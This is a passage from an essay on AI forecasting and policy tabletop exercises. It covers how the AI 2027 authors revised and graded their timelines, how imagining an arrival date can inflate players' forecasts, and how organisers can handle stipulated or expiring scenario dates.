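In April, the forecasts moved back towards earlier dates, which the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* attributed to faster progress than expected over the previous three to five months. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected that an AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. In their post's title, they wrote that the intelligence explosion looks set for 2027 "after all".

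Anyone who wrote the scenario off in January therefore did so too early. Mowshowitz thinks many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, on evidence that was already public. 2027 hasn't started, so we don't yet know whether it will discredit the work. If AGI does arrive that year, people may make the opposite mistake and credit the authors for the whole story, including the politics, which has mostly been wrong so far.

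These medians may not be directly comparable, because the project settled only in August 2026 that its forecasts assume nobody slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues admit that, before then, the project's supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for a slowdown, while some authors assumed they didn't. A designer who quotes a probability to justify a stipulated date should say which assumption it rests on, particularly if the exercise is about slowing AI down.

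### How the authors graded the scenario

The AI Futures Project has also compared the scenario with events. The method is to write a detailed story, wait, check whether the world is roughly following it, and then stretch or shrink the rest of the story to match the actual speed. If an event comes *t* months into the story and reality moves at a fraction *s* of the predicted pace, the event should arrive after

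*t* / *s* months.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts *s* at about 0.65. In the AI 2027 story, takeoff starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which moves the start to December 2027 and the end to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

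| Prediction in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead | 0 to 2 months ahead |

The overall figure depends a good deal on how the results are averaged. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but 7 of them were about computing power, so the overall figure is an average across categories instead. AI's time horizon on coding tasks grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace. The lower figure is based on the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

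The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was especially low, which caused an argument on the blog Second Thoughts. One author explained there that the score was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story. Overestimating the initial speed-up is still an error, but a different one from overestimating its growth.

In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%, but they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise may come from grading different questions. They also judged the section on mid-2026 less accurate. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects that summer, and nothing like that seems to have happened. The story's estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six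 months behind still looked about right.

The comparison had changed again by November, when Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. On that measure alone, the world was 5 months ahead of the story. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Nobody can grade a stipulated date in this way, because the organisers never claimed it was right. But the organisers can still record other predictions that don't depend on the date. In an exercise about a stolen model, for example, players might predict that the company would tell the government within a day. If a model is ever stolen, people can check whether the company did so.

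### Why an imagined date seems likelier

Participants, as well as readers, can turn a supposition into a forecast. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), the psychologist John Carroll asked people shortly before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. Carroll found something similar when he asked people to imagine a good or bad season for a college football team.

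Derek Koehler reviewed this kind of research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as if it were true can make them more confident in it. While they assume it, they interpret evidence in its light and look for more evidence that fits, and some of this carries over when they stop. A fixed-date exercise has its players treat an arrival date as true for two hours or more.

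It's hard to say how big the effect would be for AGI. Somebody who has followed AI forecasts for years may barely change their mind, while an official who had never thought about the subject may leave with a new opinion. As in RAND's 1995 sessions, some of the change may come from learning about the subject, and a simple before-and-after survey can't separate that from the effect of imagining the scenario.

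Designers can estimate how much the stipulated date shifts players' own forecasts by running two versions of the exercise. Half the groups, chosen at random, play a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2028, and the other half play one in which it arrives in 2035. Before and after the session, every player privately writes down the chance that AGI will actually arrive by the end of 2028. Suppose the average estimate rises by 12 percentage points in the 2028 groups and 4 in the 2035 groups. Spending an afternoon on AI may explain 4 of the 12 points, and the stipulated date is probably responsible for the other 8. Asking players again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

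An easier precaution is to spend the last five minutes of the session having players explain how AGI could fail to arrive by the stipulated date. This suits a group that is about to write recommendations. Psychologists have often reduced this sort of overconfidence by asking people to consider the opposite outcome.

### Whether an exercise meant to persuade can also be research

Some designers want to change players' minds. Intelligence Rising's designers chose a fast pace partly for that reason, and the AI Futures Project has moved from forecasting towards advocacy. Kokotajlo and colleagues said *AI 2027* was neither a recommendation nor an exhortation. In a Q&A on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader complained that "mere prediction" wasn't enough, because most people they knew who took the scenario seriously had despaired. The team replied that recommendations were coming, and these became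 *AI 2040*.

Near the top of their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues argue for an industry-wide pause. On December 1, Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

People who expect a disaster have good reason to argue for preventing it. That doesn't make their forecasts wrong, but readers will want to know whether they would have published a reassuring result. The project's record on this is fairly good. It lengthened its timelines during 2025, when shorter ones would have been more useful for raising the alarm, and it published a grade of 65% for its best-known work. Lifland and colleagues also admit that they may have unconsciously chosen assumptions that confirmed their existing views. They tried to set their assumptions before looking at the results, although Lifland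 had already seen a simpler model's output when he chose some of his.

An exercise designed to persuade can still be research about whatever the designers left open. If they choose the most frightening scenario they can defend, the session can't show that the threat is serious, because the scenario already assumes it. But the session can show, for example, that two departments each thought the other was in charge. The players' alarm at the end is evidence that the session was persuasive, so a report should not present it as a finding about AI.

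The wish to persuade also affects which runs get published. Organisers who want attention will be tempted to leave out a run in which officials deal with the crisis calmly, because it makes a poor story. They can guard against this by deciding before the first run what result would surprise them, and by reporting how many runs they held and how each one ended. If no result would have changed their minds, the exercise may be good training, but they shouldn't call it research.

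### When a date expires

A stipulated date can become outdated before it arrives. If companies already sell an AI more capable than the one in the scenario, players will spend the session pointing this out. An election or a merger between two of the companies in the briefing can have the same effect.

The AI Futures Project's exercise originally opened in April 2027. In mid-2026 the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a session called *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* that opens in January 2028. The starting AI has also changed, from a superhuman coder to one that works like a remote employee, matching the company's best engineers at coding and human experts at a growing range of other tasks. The organisers still recommend *AI 2027* as background reading, although in that scenario AI surpasses humans at everything in 2027, before the game begins.

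The Montréal listing is an example of a reset start, in which designers keep one opening date until it gets too close and then replace it. RAND instead uses a rolling date, setting each session 12 to 18 months ahead. The table compares a rolling date 15 months ahead with a reset start that moves from April 2027 to January 2028, assuming the change took effect in July 2026.

| Session held | Rolling date: story opens | Reset start: story opens | Reset start: distance from the session |
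|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | April 2027 | April 2027 | 15 months |
| June 2026 | September 2027 | April 2027 | 10 months |
| July 2026 | October 2027 | January 2028 | 18 months |
| December 2026 | March 2028 | January 2028 | 13 months |

A rolling date keeps the scenario equally far ahead of each group's present, which helps if the organisers want to know whether a government is getting better prepared. But groups that play in January and December face different technology, and perhaps different companies and laws. If the December groups do better, the organisers can't tell whether the government has improved or the newer scenario is easier.

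With a reset start, every group in a batch can play the same story, which makes policies easier to compare. The players still differ, since those in June have seen five more months of AI developments than those in January, and the crisis feels closer to them. The reset causes a larger problem, because the June and July groups play only a month apart but their stories open nine months apart with different AI. Their results should not be averaged together.

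The organisers can fix some of this by playing the old and new versions in the same month, with players assigned at random. If groups playing the new version are much quicker to propose nationalising the leading company, the organisers know not to interpret the same difference between last year's runs and this year's as a change of opinion. A few runs of each version can reveal a large difference, but they can't prove that the versions are equivalent. The organisers have to make this comparison before the old version becomes too dated to play.

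Dating events in months from the opening, instead of by calendar date, makes either kind of series easier to maintain. The designer still has to manually move events tied to the calendar, such as an election or the completion of a chip factory, and should record each change so that anyone comparing two runs can see what differed.

A rolling date could also damage the organisers' reputation. Someone who reads RAND's reports over several years could conclude that RAND always thinks the crisis is 18 months away and never admits to being wrong. Stating the rule in every report removes most of this risk. Leaving the year out of the exercise's name also helps, as the Montréal organisers' experience suggests.

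The scenario sheet can include an expiry date and a list of events that would retire the scenario sooner. An exercise that assumes AGI arrives in June 2029 might expire at the end of 2027 or when a company sells an AI that meets the exercise's definition of AGI, whichever comes first. Otherwise, people tend to keep using an old scenario because the handouts are already printed.

The first page of the results needs a short statement about the assumed date, because journalists are most likely to copy from that page. The statement should give the probability that AGI arrives *by* that date, since the probability that it arrives in that exact month will be tiny whichever month the organisers choose. Here is an example for an invented exercise.

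> This exercise assumed that AGI (AI that does nearly all intellectual work as well as people) arrives in June 2029, two years after play begins. This is not a prediction. The organisers chose a date within the current government's term and put the chance of arrival by then at roughly 50%. All eight runs used the same companies, laws and crisis. The confusion over who could shut down a model would probably also occur with other arrival dates. The preference for emergency powers over a new agency depends on the short lead time.
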